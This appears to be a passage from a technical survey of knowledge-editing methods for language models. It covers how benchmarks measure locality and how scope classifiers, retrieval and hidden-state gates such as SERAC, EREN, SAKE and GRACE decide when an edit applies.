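zsRE's negatives are usually questions with no connection to the edit. An editor has to be quite crude to disturb those. Fang and colleagues describe the separation between edits and negatives as trivial on zsRE. In their harder version of the test, Mitchell and colleagues replaced these with negatives that resembled the edits. For an edit to the class of the ship USS Lawrence, for instance, the negative asked about the class of USS Sumner. With ten edits at once, fine-tuning's drawdown doubled from 5.4% to 10.9%, and MEND's rose from 18.7% to 25.5%.

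CounterFact has 21,919 records. For its negative examples, Meng and colleagues collected prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true. The Darrieux record has ten such prompts, all about native speakers of French. They test whether the new answer spreads to other subjects, but not whether other facts about Darrieux, such as her profession, have changed. This is a large gap for MEMIT, because Ye and colleagues found that it mostly disturbs other facts about the edited subject.

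In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs for eight intervals between February and July 2024. They paired each changed fact with one that had a similar subject and relation but a different answer, then had a language model write the questions. To pass, an editing method often has to change one fact about a subject while preserving a closely related one. The pipeline is automatic, so they can keep adding newer facts, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

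The same editor may thus have a high locality score on zsRE and a lower one on WikiBigEdit. Even within one dataset, the score depends on how scope is defined. Chen and colleagues found that over a third of the sampled out-of-scope examples in CounterFact had wrong labels, so the dataset sometimes penalizes an editor for a correct change.

### CounterFact+: stating the edit before the question

An edit can also cause damage that appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes using ROME to make GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. If the text then mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican". The paper calls these side effects loud facts. CounterFact's standard prompts would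 not reveal them, because those prompts never mention the edited subject.

Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each negative. The Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct continuation is still "French". The researchers made single edits to three models and measured comparison accuracy on both versions. On GPT-J, the largest of the three, the results were:

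| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | 20 points |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 points |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 points |

FT-L fine-tunes a single layer and limits how far any weight can move. It had no advantage on CounterFact, but it ranked first on the longer prompts. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), ROME fell even further, from 76% to 14%.

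Even the unedited model lost 20 points. Language models tend to repeat recent words in the prompt, so the added sentence makes "English" more likely without any edit. The raw CounterFact+ score therefore overstates the damage from editing. But ROME and MEMIT lost more than twice as many points as the unedited model, and repetition alone does not explain the difference.

KL divergence handles this problem better because it compares the edited and original models on the same prompt, including the added sentence. On GPT-J, the added sentence multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for FT-L. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found these failures by inspecting outputs by hand, which they caution does not scale. They did not test longer conversations or several edits at once. There were early signs that the failures were less severe in larger models, although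 the unedited models also improved with size.

### The case against fixed answers

In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that tests of locality should not rely on reference answers at all. They objected that exact match is far too strict when the reference differs from the original model's answer or is only one of many acceptable wordings. Token accuracy and comparison accuracy are too lenient, because the wording of the answer can determine the result regardless of the question. Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Finally, each test item is scored as either right or wrong, so a gradual change does not affect the score until it crosses a threshold.

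In a test of how often these problems occur, the unedited Llama 3 8B answered 2,000 of the questions that zsRE uses to test locality. Another language model judged that only 33% of its answers agreed with the reference. Even among those answers, exact match was 0.5%, because the model almost never used the reference's exact wording. Token accuracy was 40.6% for the questions the model got right and 37.6% for those it got wrong, so a score meant to show whether knowledge survives an edit barely depends on whether the model had that knowledge before the edit. CounterFact did better but had the same weakness. Its comparison accuracy was 97.6% where the model agreed with the reference and still 81.2% where it did not.

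Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores respond to a known change in how strongly an editor protects other knowledge. MEMIT has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how strongly it penalizes changes to the model's processing of other text. The normal value is 15,000. They varied it from 150 to 1.5 million, making 2,000 edits at once each time.

As an alternative to fixed answers they proposed KL divergence and a measure called top-$k$ overlap. If $S_k(q)$ and $S_k^*(q)$ are the $k$ most probable next tokens after question $q$, before and after editing, the overlap is

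$$\frac{|S_k(q) \cap S_k^*(q)|}{k}$$

A larger $k$ includes more of the distribution, and the result is still a percentage that people can interpret. For Llama 3 8B on zsRE, the scores were:

| Protection ($\lambda$) | Token accuracy | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| 15,000 | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% | 70.3% |
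| 150 | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% | 59.7% |

With the weakest protection, the edited model's top token differed from the unedited model's after 70% of the unrelated questions, yet its token accuracy was higher. Readers of a paper that reported only token accuracy could conclude that the edits had done no harm.

The choice of measure also affects which editor appears best. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on zsRE and on CounterFact and compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ was 0.10 for measures based on fixed answers and 0.82 for the proposed measures. Some disagreement is expected because the two datasets use different kinds of negatives. But the proposed measures gave stable rankings on the same questions, so most of the instability must come from the fixed answers.

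Liu and colleagues' evidence is weaker against comparison accuracy than against token accuracy. On CounterFact with Llama, comparison accuracy varied by less than 3 points across the settings of $\lambda$, but it ranked them in nearly the right order ($\tau = 0.87$). On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by 17 points as protection weakened and ranked the settings in exactly the right order. The test is also somewhat circular, because MEMIT's penalty limits changes to the model's internal outputs, and KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap measure change as well, so one would expect them to agree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty does not fully determine locality.

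The proposed measures use only the first token after the question, so they still have part of the wording problem. A model that used to begin with "The continent is" and now begins with "Antarctica" has a different first token but may be giving the same answer. After 2,000 edits with short answers, a model may well have shifted to a shorter style, so some of the 70% could be harmless. Top-1 overlap is the share of unchanged answers applied to a single token. Papers that compare complete answers before and after the edit, as Mitchell and colleagues do, avoid the objections to reference answers, but such comparisons still miss gradual shifts in probability.

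### Letting the model write the whole answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* examined how much the usual test procedure inflates scores. It introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and tested six editors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The usual procedure gives the model the bare question, supplies the correct tokens as the model generates its answer, cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, and counts matching tokens. The alternative adds a short instruction, lets the model write until it stops, and has another language model judge the result. Under the alternative, average reliability for single edits fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

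Controlled tests on Llama 3 8B separated the causes. For ROME, with the instruction in place, ending teacher forcing lowered the share of matching tokens from 93% to 85%. Letting the model decide where to stop had a larger effect, lowering the share of answers that the judge accepted from 78% to 56%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd. The usual procedure cuts off the output before this extra text appears.

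Locality scores also depend on the evaluation procedure. Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the reference token before the model continues, so an early disturbance can't affect the rest of the answer. After single QAEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, ROME's locality was 98% under the usual procedure and 92% under the realistic one. For FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, it fell from 92% to 61%, while GRACE stayed at 100% under both. The two procedures differ in several ways, so teacher forcing may account for only part of these drops. All the locality questions in QAEdit came from zsRE, so FT-M scored 61% on questions unrelated to the edits, which are the easiest kind of negative.

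## Scope classifiers and retrieval of edits stored as text

SERAC stores edits as text outside the model and uses two small networks, one to determine whether an edit applies and one to answer when it does. Later methods put the stored text into the prompt and rely more on the language model itself.

### How SERAC processes an input

SERAC's scope classifier $g(z, x)$ estimates the probability that input $x$ falls within the scope of edit $z$. The answering model $h(z, x)$, which Mitchell and colleagues call the counterfactual model, produces an answer from the edit and the input together. Each input goes through these steps:

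1. The classifier scores the input against every stored edit.
2. SERAC selects the edit with the highest score, $z^*$.
3. If that score is at least 0.5, the answering model receives the selected edit and the input, and its output is the final answer. If the score is lower, the base model $f$ receives the input alone.

Written as an equation, the edited system $\tilde{f}$ is

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

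Suppose the memory holds two edits, "Who is the UK prime minister? Andy Burnham" and "Who is the Sun Public License named after? Sun Micro Devices". A user asks "Which politician now heads the British government?", and the classifier gives the edits scores of 0.94 and 0.01 (all scores here are invented). The answering model receives the Burnham edit with the question and outputs "Andy Burnham". For "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the scores are 0.30 and 0.01, so the base model answers. Its answer is the same as before the edits because the base model hasn't changed. If the classifier had given the Burnham edit a score of 0.60 for the Canadian question, the edit would have misfired, meaning it would have applied to an out-of-scope input.

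The classifier learns from a set of sample edits. For each one, the sampling functions $I$ and $O$ supply an in-scope input $x_{\text{in}}$ and an out-of-scope input $x_{\text{out}}$, and training minimizes

$$\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) + \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}})\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the samples. With natural logarithms, the score of 0.30 for the Canadian question would add 0.36 to the loss, while a score of 0.90 would add 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The answering model trains separately, and only on in-scope examples.

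The classifier and the answering model are both small. In the question-answering tests, they were distilBERT and T5-small, and the base model was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. Neither network uses the base model's internals, so a developer can train them once and attach them to other models. The order of edits doesn't matter, because each edit is added to the memory.

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten edits at once on QA-hard, their question set with true/false forms, entailed facts and hard negatives. It answered 91.3% of in-scope inputs correctly, with a drawdown of 2.8%. They compared it with a lookup that returned a stored answer whenever an input's hidden state was close enough to that of an earlier edit. The lookup scored 94.4% on plain rewordings but only 51.5% on QA-hard. It can only return stored answers, so it fails on every in-scope question that needs a different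 one, such as a true/false question when the stored answer is "Andy Burnham". On fact-checking, SERAC reached 87.7%, and no other method exceeded 63%.

### Where SERAC's errors come from

Because SERAC separates the scope decision from the answer, Mitchell and colleagues could measure each component's accuracy:

| Inputs | Classifier, QA-hard | Answering model, QA-hard | Classifier, fact-checking |
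|---|---|---|---|
| Easy in-scope | 98.5% | 99.6% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| Hard in-scope | 85.5% | 98.7% | |
| Easy out-of-scope | 99.6% | 12.3% | 99.3% |
| Hard out-of-scope | 96.7% | 4.2% | 70.6% |

On hard in-scope questions, the classifier missed the edit 14.5% of the time, while the answering model got only 1.3% wrong. Deciding whether the edit applied therefore caused far more errors than working out its consequences. On fact-checking, the answering model was slightly less accurate than the classifier on in-scope claims (87.5% against 90.9%), but most of the editor's errors came from hard negatives, where it wrongly applied an edit 29.4% of the time.

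A misfire nearly always produces a wrong answer, since the small answering model was right on only 4.2% of the hard negatives in QA-hard. Chen and colleagues point out that this model lacks the base model's knowledge, so it cannot ignore the edit and reproduce the original answer. It was also never trained to do so.

### Comparing two vectors or reading the pair together

SERAC's classifier comes in two versions. The cheaper one converts the edit and the input separately into vectors $e(z)$ and $e(x)$, called embeddings, and computes the score from the distance between them:

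$$g(z, x) = \exp\!\big(-\lVert e(z) - e(x) \rVert^2\big)$$

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$. Each edit's predicted scope is thus a ball of the same radius, and training has to arrange the vectors so that in-scope inputs fall inside it. The other version gives the classifier both texts at once, so that attention can compare them word by word. These are the results with distilBERT and ten edits:

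| Classifier | QA-hard success | QA-hard drawdown | Fact-checking success | Fact-checking drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings | 92.1% | 2.9% | 79.2% | 24.7% |
| Joint reading | 98.3% | 0.9% | 83.1% | 7.4% |

Joint reading helps because the model computes each embedding without access to the text it will be compared with. A single vector has to summarize the whole sentence, so small details can get lost. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two claims that differ only in whether the United States has had 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. The two embeddings may be almost identical, but a classifier that reads both claims can compare the numbers directly. Using a larger network made less difference. With BERT-base in place of distilBERT, the embedding classifier's drawdown on fact-checking was still 24.7%.

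Joint reading takes more computation than separate embeddings because it needs a new pass for every pair of input and edit. A memory of 10,000 edits would require 10,000 passes per question. With separate embeddings, SERAC processes each edit once and stores its vector, so a new input needs only one embedding and a quick search for the nearest stored vector. With only ten edits, joint reading raised the processing time for a fact-checking input from 7 to 19 milliseconds. On question answering, the embedding version raised it from 87 to 92 milliseconds.

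### Showing the model where an edit stops

IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, has no separate classifier. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put the new fact into the prompt together with up to 32 worked examples of how far an edit should reach. Each example states some other new fact, then a prompt and the right response to it. For the false statement "The capital of Australia is Perth", the three kinds of example could look like this:

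- A copy example repeats the edit prompt: "The capital of Australia is" → Perth.
- An update example rewords it: "Australia's seat of government is in" → Perth.
- A retain example asks about something outside the scope: "The capital of Canada is" → Ottawa.

IKE chooses examples whose facts resemble the current edit, using the similarity of their embeddings, and puts the most similar ones last. The language model then has to infer from the examples whether the user's question falls within the scope of the edit. Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. They used GPT-J and CounterFact and measured comparison accuracy:

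| Text added to the prompt | Paraphrases: new answer preferred | Other subjects: old answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited model) | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| The new fact alone | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| The fact and 32 examples | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| The same, without update examples | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, without retain examples | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| The fact and 32 randomly chosen examples | 95.8% | 45.0% |

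The retain examples have the largest effect. Without them, locality falls well below its level with the new fact alone, presumably because every remaining example shows the model repeating a new answer. Removing the update examples improves locality but makes the model miss more paraphrases, so the mix of examples determines the balance between generalization and locality.

IKE also did well on other facts about the edited subject, where ROME is weak. Zheng and colleagues counted an edit as a failure if the new answer's probability on the edited relation was less than 1.1 times its average probability on other relations of the same subject. ROME failed on 24.1% of edits and IKE on 1.7%, though stating the new fact alone failed on only 1.0%.

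Larger models used the examples better. With OPT-175B, IKE's locality was 85.1%, less than two points below the unedited model's. But a single edit needs up to 32 examples in the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of edits may not fit. Their main tests also supply the relevant edit, whereas a deployed system would have to find it.

Without a gate, IKE can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the edit. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran IKE on Llama-2-7B with zsRE and reports 99.6% reliability, 99.2% generalization and 64.1% locality.

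More recent versions choose the examples with a trained retriever instead of a fixed rule. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) selects the retain examples separately for each question. In one case, IKE mixed examples about languages into an edit about a location and failed on the original prompt and its paraphrase. The retriever chose only examples about locations and succeeded on both. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses training to set the order and proportions of the three kinds of example, to avoid improving edit success while making answers about unrelated facts worse.

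### Asking the language model whether an edit is relevant

EREN, the method of Chen and colleagues, stores edits as short statements called notes. It combines a cheap search with joint reading:

1. An embedding model retrieves the five notes most similar to the question.
2. The language model receives these notes and the question, with the instruction to say "unanswerable" if the notes don't contain the answer.
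3. If the model gives an answer, EREN uses it. If the model says "unanswerable", EREN asks the question again without the notes.

The language model thus receives at most five notes per question, however many the memory holds. It also answers out-of-scope questions, so EREN needs no separate answering model.

The separate check for relevance is essential. Chen and colleagues made 1,024 edits, one after another, to FLAN-T5-XL, a model trained to follow instructions, using a cleaned version of CounterFact:

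| Editor | In-scope questions answered correctly | Out-of-scope answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Notes read and question answered in one step | 98.4% | 24.5% |
| SERAC | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| SERAC with similar questions as extra negatives | 93.9% | 75.3% |
| EREN | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The one-step version applied edits best, but it changed three quarters of the answers that should have stayed the same. EREN also preserved 95.9% of answers about unrelated facts on the edited subject, the hard negatives on which SERAC did worst.

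The comparison is not entirely fair to SERAC. Chen and colleagues trained it on zsRE and tested it on the other datasets without further training, to see how the editors performed on unfamiliar data. The cleaning may also have helped EREN. The cleaning step used a language model to keep only out-of-scope questions clearly unrelated to the edit statement, which probably removed some of the most difficult cases along with the wrong labels.

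EREN depends on a model that follows instructions well. When Chen and colleagues replaced FLAN-T5 with a T5 model without instruction tuning, the combined score for success and preservation fell by about half, mostly because the model could no longer ignore irrelevant notes. Retrieving more notes helps with questions that require several passages, but in that test the share of out-of-scope answers preserved fell from 95.7% to 89.1% as the number of notes grew.

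SERAC, IKE and EREN don't need access to the base model's weights or hidden states, so they can be used with closed models. Chen and colleagues ran EREN on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. EREN worked less well there than with FLAN-T5, partly because the test required exact wording and GPT-3.5 gave more conversational answers.

### Detecting scope before changing a hidden state

A scope check can also control a change inside the network. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) introduced SAKE, which modifies the model's last hidden state whenever an input falls within an edit's scope. To prepare an edit, they have another language model write 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt and, for some tests, prompts about the edit's consequences. They record the hidden states that these prompts produce with the old answer and with the new one. From the two sets they compute a map $m(h) = Ah + b$, which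 gives the old states the mean and spread of the new ones.

When an input $x$ arrives, SAKE computes its representation $r(x)$ and applies the map only if

$$\lVert r(x) - c \rVert < \epsilon$$

Here $c$ is the center of the edit's own prompts and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the developer sets. Scialanga and colleagues consider representing the input with either the hidden states that the edited model already computes or the output of a separate embedding model. For their threshold test on CounterFact, they used prompt embeddings and Euclidean distance. They note that a trained classifier like SERAC's might detect scope better, but they chose a threshold because it needs little computation.

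The SAKE paper varied the threshold for applying an edit, using 150 CounterFact edits. As the threshold rose, SAKE applied the edit to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated prompts. The best setting differed between datasets. On CounterFact, the paper used 6.75 for both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. On RippleEdits, whose negatives include other facts about the same subject, it used 5.5 for GPT-2 XL and 5.3 for Llama-2-7B. A developer who edits a new kind of fact would probably have to tune the threshold again.

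The scope check largely determines SAKE's locality. Scialanga and colleagues attached the same check to ActAdd, a simpler method that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, locality was 84.5% for SAKE and 82.8% for ActAdd, although SAKE gave the new answer for far more paraphrases (84.9% against 29.8%).

However, a gate doesn't guarantee better locality than a weight edit. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 93.5% for locality on CounterFact, and SAKE scored 85.6%. CounterFact measures this with questions about other subjects, which ROME disturbs relatively little. On RippleEdits questions about other facts about the same subject, SAKE scored 56.9% and ROME 29.9%, but SAKE still changed or lost many answers that it should have preserved.

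### When the model ignores the retrieved edit

Retrieving the right edit is not enough if the model doesn't use it when answering. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by keeping SERAC's classifier but giving the retrieved edit to the base model instead of SERAC's answering model. Success fell from 98.6% to 48.7% on plain rewordings and from 91.3% to 27.8% on QA-hard. Both versions retrieved the same edits, so the difference comes from how the two models used them. SERAC's answering model follows the edit because it was trained only on examples in which the edit matters, whereas the base model had learned to answer questions without any accompanying text.

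Instruction training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues found that when EREN retrieved only a few notes, it answered correctly much less often than it retrieved the right note. They suspect that FLAN-T5 had trouble with a context of one or two sentences because it had trained on longer passages.

A user can also undo an edit stored as text by disputing it in the prompt. Scialanga and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact into the prompt, then added text that either claimed the right answer was something else or explicitly proposed the old answer. GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B kept the new answer in at most 4% of cases. With SAKE, they kept it in at least 92%, because SAKE changes the hidden state directly and doesn't depend on the prompt to make the edit. Both models are old and had no instruction training, so disputing an edit may well work less often on current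 chatbots.

### Retrieval-based editing since 2025

Retrieval now outperforms weight edits when a system has to absorb many facts. Thede and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a text store and adds the results to the prompt, beat every editing method they tried on WikiBigEdit's measures of edit success, generalization and locality. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found that SCR, a deliberately simple retrieval method, outperformed all the weight-changing editors they tested, including on models with 13 and 14 billion parameters.

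Retrieval still handles multi-step questions poorly. In Thede and colleagues' tests, it left accuracy on them close to its level before the updates. The search found the first step's fact less than half the time and the second step's even less often. The second fact is probably harder to find because the question doesn't name its subject. For example, "Where did the UK prime minister take a first degree?" doesn't mention Andy Burnham, so a similarity search may miss a note about his education. The result is a missed edit, meaning an edit not applied to an in-scope input.

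Splitting a multi-hop question into simpler ones can help. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) does this and checks each simpler question against the edits. If one shares its subject or its relation with any edit, the system searches the edited facts first. This rule is deliberately broad, to avoid falling back on outdated knowledge when a search fails. It would also send the question about Canada's prime minister to the edited facts, so the system needs later steps to discard irrelevant edits.

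Several recent editors check relevance separately after retrieval, as EREN does. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for relying on shallow similarity, which can retrieve irrelevant edits and miss necessary ones. It trains a selector on labeled pairs to judge whether each retrieved fact is relevant to the question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses the same two steps for questions about images. It retrieves a stored edit, then checks whether the edit applies, using an encoder trained to separate in-scope from out-of-scope inputs.

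Common benchmarks may be unable to show whether scope checks help. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) took 1,689 questions from CounterFact, MQuAKE and a third dataset, WikiUpdate, and tried every available action on each: repeating the stored edit, reasoning over retrieved text, or ignoring the memory. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that gave the right answer, so even a perfect scope classifier could not have raised the score by choosing it. In ordinary use, most questions concern none of the stored edits. A system that always used its memory could do well on these 1,689 questions and still change many answers it should leave alone, as the one-step version of EREN did.

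## Gates that compare hidden states with stored keys

Rewordings of a question often produce similar hidden states, so an editor can save the hidden state of each edit prompt as a key and apply the edit when the hidden state of a new input is close to that key. This gate doesn't need the text of the edit, a trained classifier, or extra text in the prompt.

### A lookup of stored answers

The simplest gate of this kind is the lookup that Mitchell and colleagues compared with SERAC. It dates from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), the paper that introduced MEND. For each edit, the lookup averages the final hidden states of the edit prompt $x_e$ and stores this average, $\bar h(x_e)$, with the new answer. When a new input $x$ arrives, it computes the same average and finds the nearest stored one. It returns the stored answer if

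$$\lVert \bar h(x) - \bar h(x_e) \rVert < \delta$$

Otherwise the model answers as usual. Mitchell and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2.75 for every question-answering edit and to 4 for every fact-checking edit.

With ten edits at once, the lookup changed 5.1% of out-of-scope answers on the ordinary question set and 13.2% on QA-hard, which includes hard negatives. On the fact-checking task it changed only 1%, but it got just 56.5% of in-scope claims right, little better than guessing. The lookup can't edit a chatbot's attitudes, because a descriptor such as "Topic: jazz Sentiment: positive" contains no answer to store.

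### GRACE's codebook

GRACE gives each key its own radius, and it stores a vector where the lookup stores a finished answer. The operator chooses one layer of the model, and GRACE wraps that layer with a codebook. Each entry has three main parts:

- The key $k_i$ is the hidden state that enters the layer when the model processes the edit prompt.
- The value $v_i$ is a vector that can replace the layer's output.
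- The radius $\epsilon_i$ is the distance from the key within which the entry applies.

The entry also records the edit's answer, which GRACE needs only when it updates the codebook. Let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the layer for a new input, $F(h)$ the layer's normal output, and $k_{i^*}$ the key nearest to $h$. The wrapped layer then outputs

$$\begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } \lVert h - k_{i^*} \rVert < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ F(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

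GRACE checks only the radius of the key nearest to the input. If the input lies outside that radius, GRACE uses the original layer's output, and the model behaves exactly as it did before editing. This happens even when the input is within the larger radius of a key farther away.

To train a value, GRACE replaces the layer's output with a starting vector, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far the result is from the desired answer. It then adjusts the vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. Hartvigsen and colleagues used up to 100 steps per edit and needed a very high learning rate of 1.0, because the method influences the output only through one vector at one layer.

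A transformer has a separate hidden state for every token, so GRACE also needs a rule for which token to compare and which to replace. In models that generate text, it compares the last token of the prompt with the keys and replaces the layer's output for that token only. In classification, it replaces the output at every position with the stored value, so the value has a greater effect on the result. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried both approaches on question answering. In an early layer, replacing only the last token preserved the original task best and did about as well on the edits, but in a late layer the pattern reversed.

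The layers after the codebook still process the value, so a single vector can lead the model to write a whole sentence. But GRACE trains that vector for one answer and doesn't update other answers that follow from it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

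### Adding, expanding and splitting keys

When the operator submits a new edit, GRACE measures the distance $d$ from its hidden state to the nearest key and compares $d$ with that key's radius plus the initial radius, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. There are three possible operations:

- **Add:** If $d$ is greater than the sum, or the codebook is empty, GRACE stores a new key with radius $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ and trains a value for it.
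- **Expand:** If $d$ is no greater than the sum and the two edits have the same answer, GRACE increases the existing key's radius by $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. It stores no new key.
- **Split:** If $d$ is no greater than the sum but the answers differ, GRACE adds a new key with its own value and sets the radius of both keys to $d/2$.

Suppose the hidden states lie on a line and the initial radius is 1. The positions below are invented:

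| Edit | Position | Operation | Radius of key A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK prime minister?" → Andy Burnham | 0 | Add key A | 1 |
| "Which politician now heads the British government?" → Andy Burnham | 1.5 | Expand A | 2 |
| An edit with a different answer, about Canada's prime minister | −2.4 | Split: add key B with radius 1.2 | 1.2 |

The second edit is 1.5 from A, which is within the limit of 1 + 1 = 2, so GRACE expands A's radius. The third edit, about Canada, is 2.4 from A and the limit is now 2 + 1 = 3, so GRACE splits the keys and gives each a radius of 1.2. The reworded British question at 1.5 now lies outside A's radius and has no key of its own. GRACE therefore defers to the original layer and the model answers "Starmer" again, which undoes the earlier edit about Britain.

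The loss may not be permanent, because A expands again, to 2.2, if someone reports the error. The split wasn't needed to keep the two edits apart. The deferral rule uses only the nearest key, so without the split, every input closer to A than to B would still have gone to A. Shrinking the radii makes misfires on unrelated inputs less likely, but GRACE doesn't check whether earlier edits still lie within the smaller radius.

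### GRACE's original tests

Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a version of T5 with 60 million parameters, using questions from zsRE. They made 1,000 edits in sequence, then measured how well the model answered the edited questions and those of its original task, Natural Questions. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between an answer and the reference:

| Editor | Edited questions | Original task |
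|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning, with periodic retraining on all earlier edits | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| MEND | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Defer | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.69 |

GRACE had the best balance by a wide margin. MEND was at a disadvantage because it had no sample edits to train on beforehand. Defer, a simplified version of SERAC, had the same restriction, and its scores matched the unedited model's. GRACE doesn't change the model's weights, so its drop from 0.72 to 0.69 on the original task must come from the gate activating on inputs unrelated to the edits.

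GRACE stored the 1,000 edits in 137 keys, about seven edits per key. Sharing keys was easier on this dataset because the edits were 200 questions in five wordings each. The codebook held 210,569 numbers, equal to 0.35% of the model's parameter count.

The score of 0.96 covers wordings that GRACE had already received as edits. To test unseen wordings, Hartvigsen and colleagues set some aside and recorded which fell within the radius of any key. With an initial radius of 0.1, about 60% eventually did, but GRACE needed 547 keys for 1,000 inputs. Unseen wordings that matched a key usually got the right answer, so most failures came from wordings that matched no key.

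The other two tasks gave more mixed results. One used BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, to sort US Supreme Court documents by topic. After 381 edits, accuracy on the documents the edits targeted had risen from 0.55 to 0.82, but accuracy on older documents had fallen from 0.99 to 0.81. This large drop means the gate often applied edits to documents they weren't meant for, presumably because long legal documents on different topics can have similar hidden states.

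In the last task, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to replace false sentences in generated biographies with correct ones from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. It fell from 132.7 to 7.1 on the corrected sentences and barely changed on ordinary web text. But GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits, because nearly every edit had a different answer. The dataset has no paraphrases, so this task didn't test generalization.

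Searching the codebook made the small T5 model 1.32 times slower on average. The delay stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 keys, because the hardware can compare an input with all the keys at once. The delay would increase if the codebook outgrew the available memory.

### Choosing the initial radius

The main settings in GRACE are the initial radius and the choice of layer, which a later section covers. A larger radius lets each key cover more rewordings, which improves generalization and reduces the number of keys needed, but it also makes misfires more common. In tests with 1,000 zsRE edits to an early layer, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that raising the radius from 0.1 to 3.0 lowered performance on both the original task and earlier edits. With the smallest radius, the codebook grew to about 600 keys, while many other settings needed about 200.

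This distance has no natural unit, and the right value depends on the model, the layer and how the editor computes its keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 0.5 for T5 on zsRE. MELO, a related method, used 75 for a T5 model of the same size and 10 for a larger one. An operator has to find the right value by testing, which requires examples of inputs that the edits should and shouldn't affect. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest tuning the radius on outside data or rebuilding the codebook from time to time.

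Good results on T5 do not carry over to the models most people now use. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole input before the model starts to answer, whereas Llama and similar models have only a decoder. Wang and colleagues tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 for GRACE on LLaMA-2-7B, and generalization was low with all four. This is partly because repeated splits shrink the radii, and partly because the last token's hidden state often reflects wording more than meaning.

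### MELO: a match selects added weights

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MELO*, keep the comparison of hidden states but change what a match does. Instead of replacing a hidden state with a fixed vector, a match adds a small set of weights to several later layers. MELO builds these from LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

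$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

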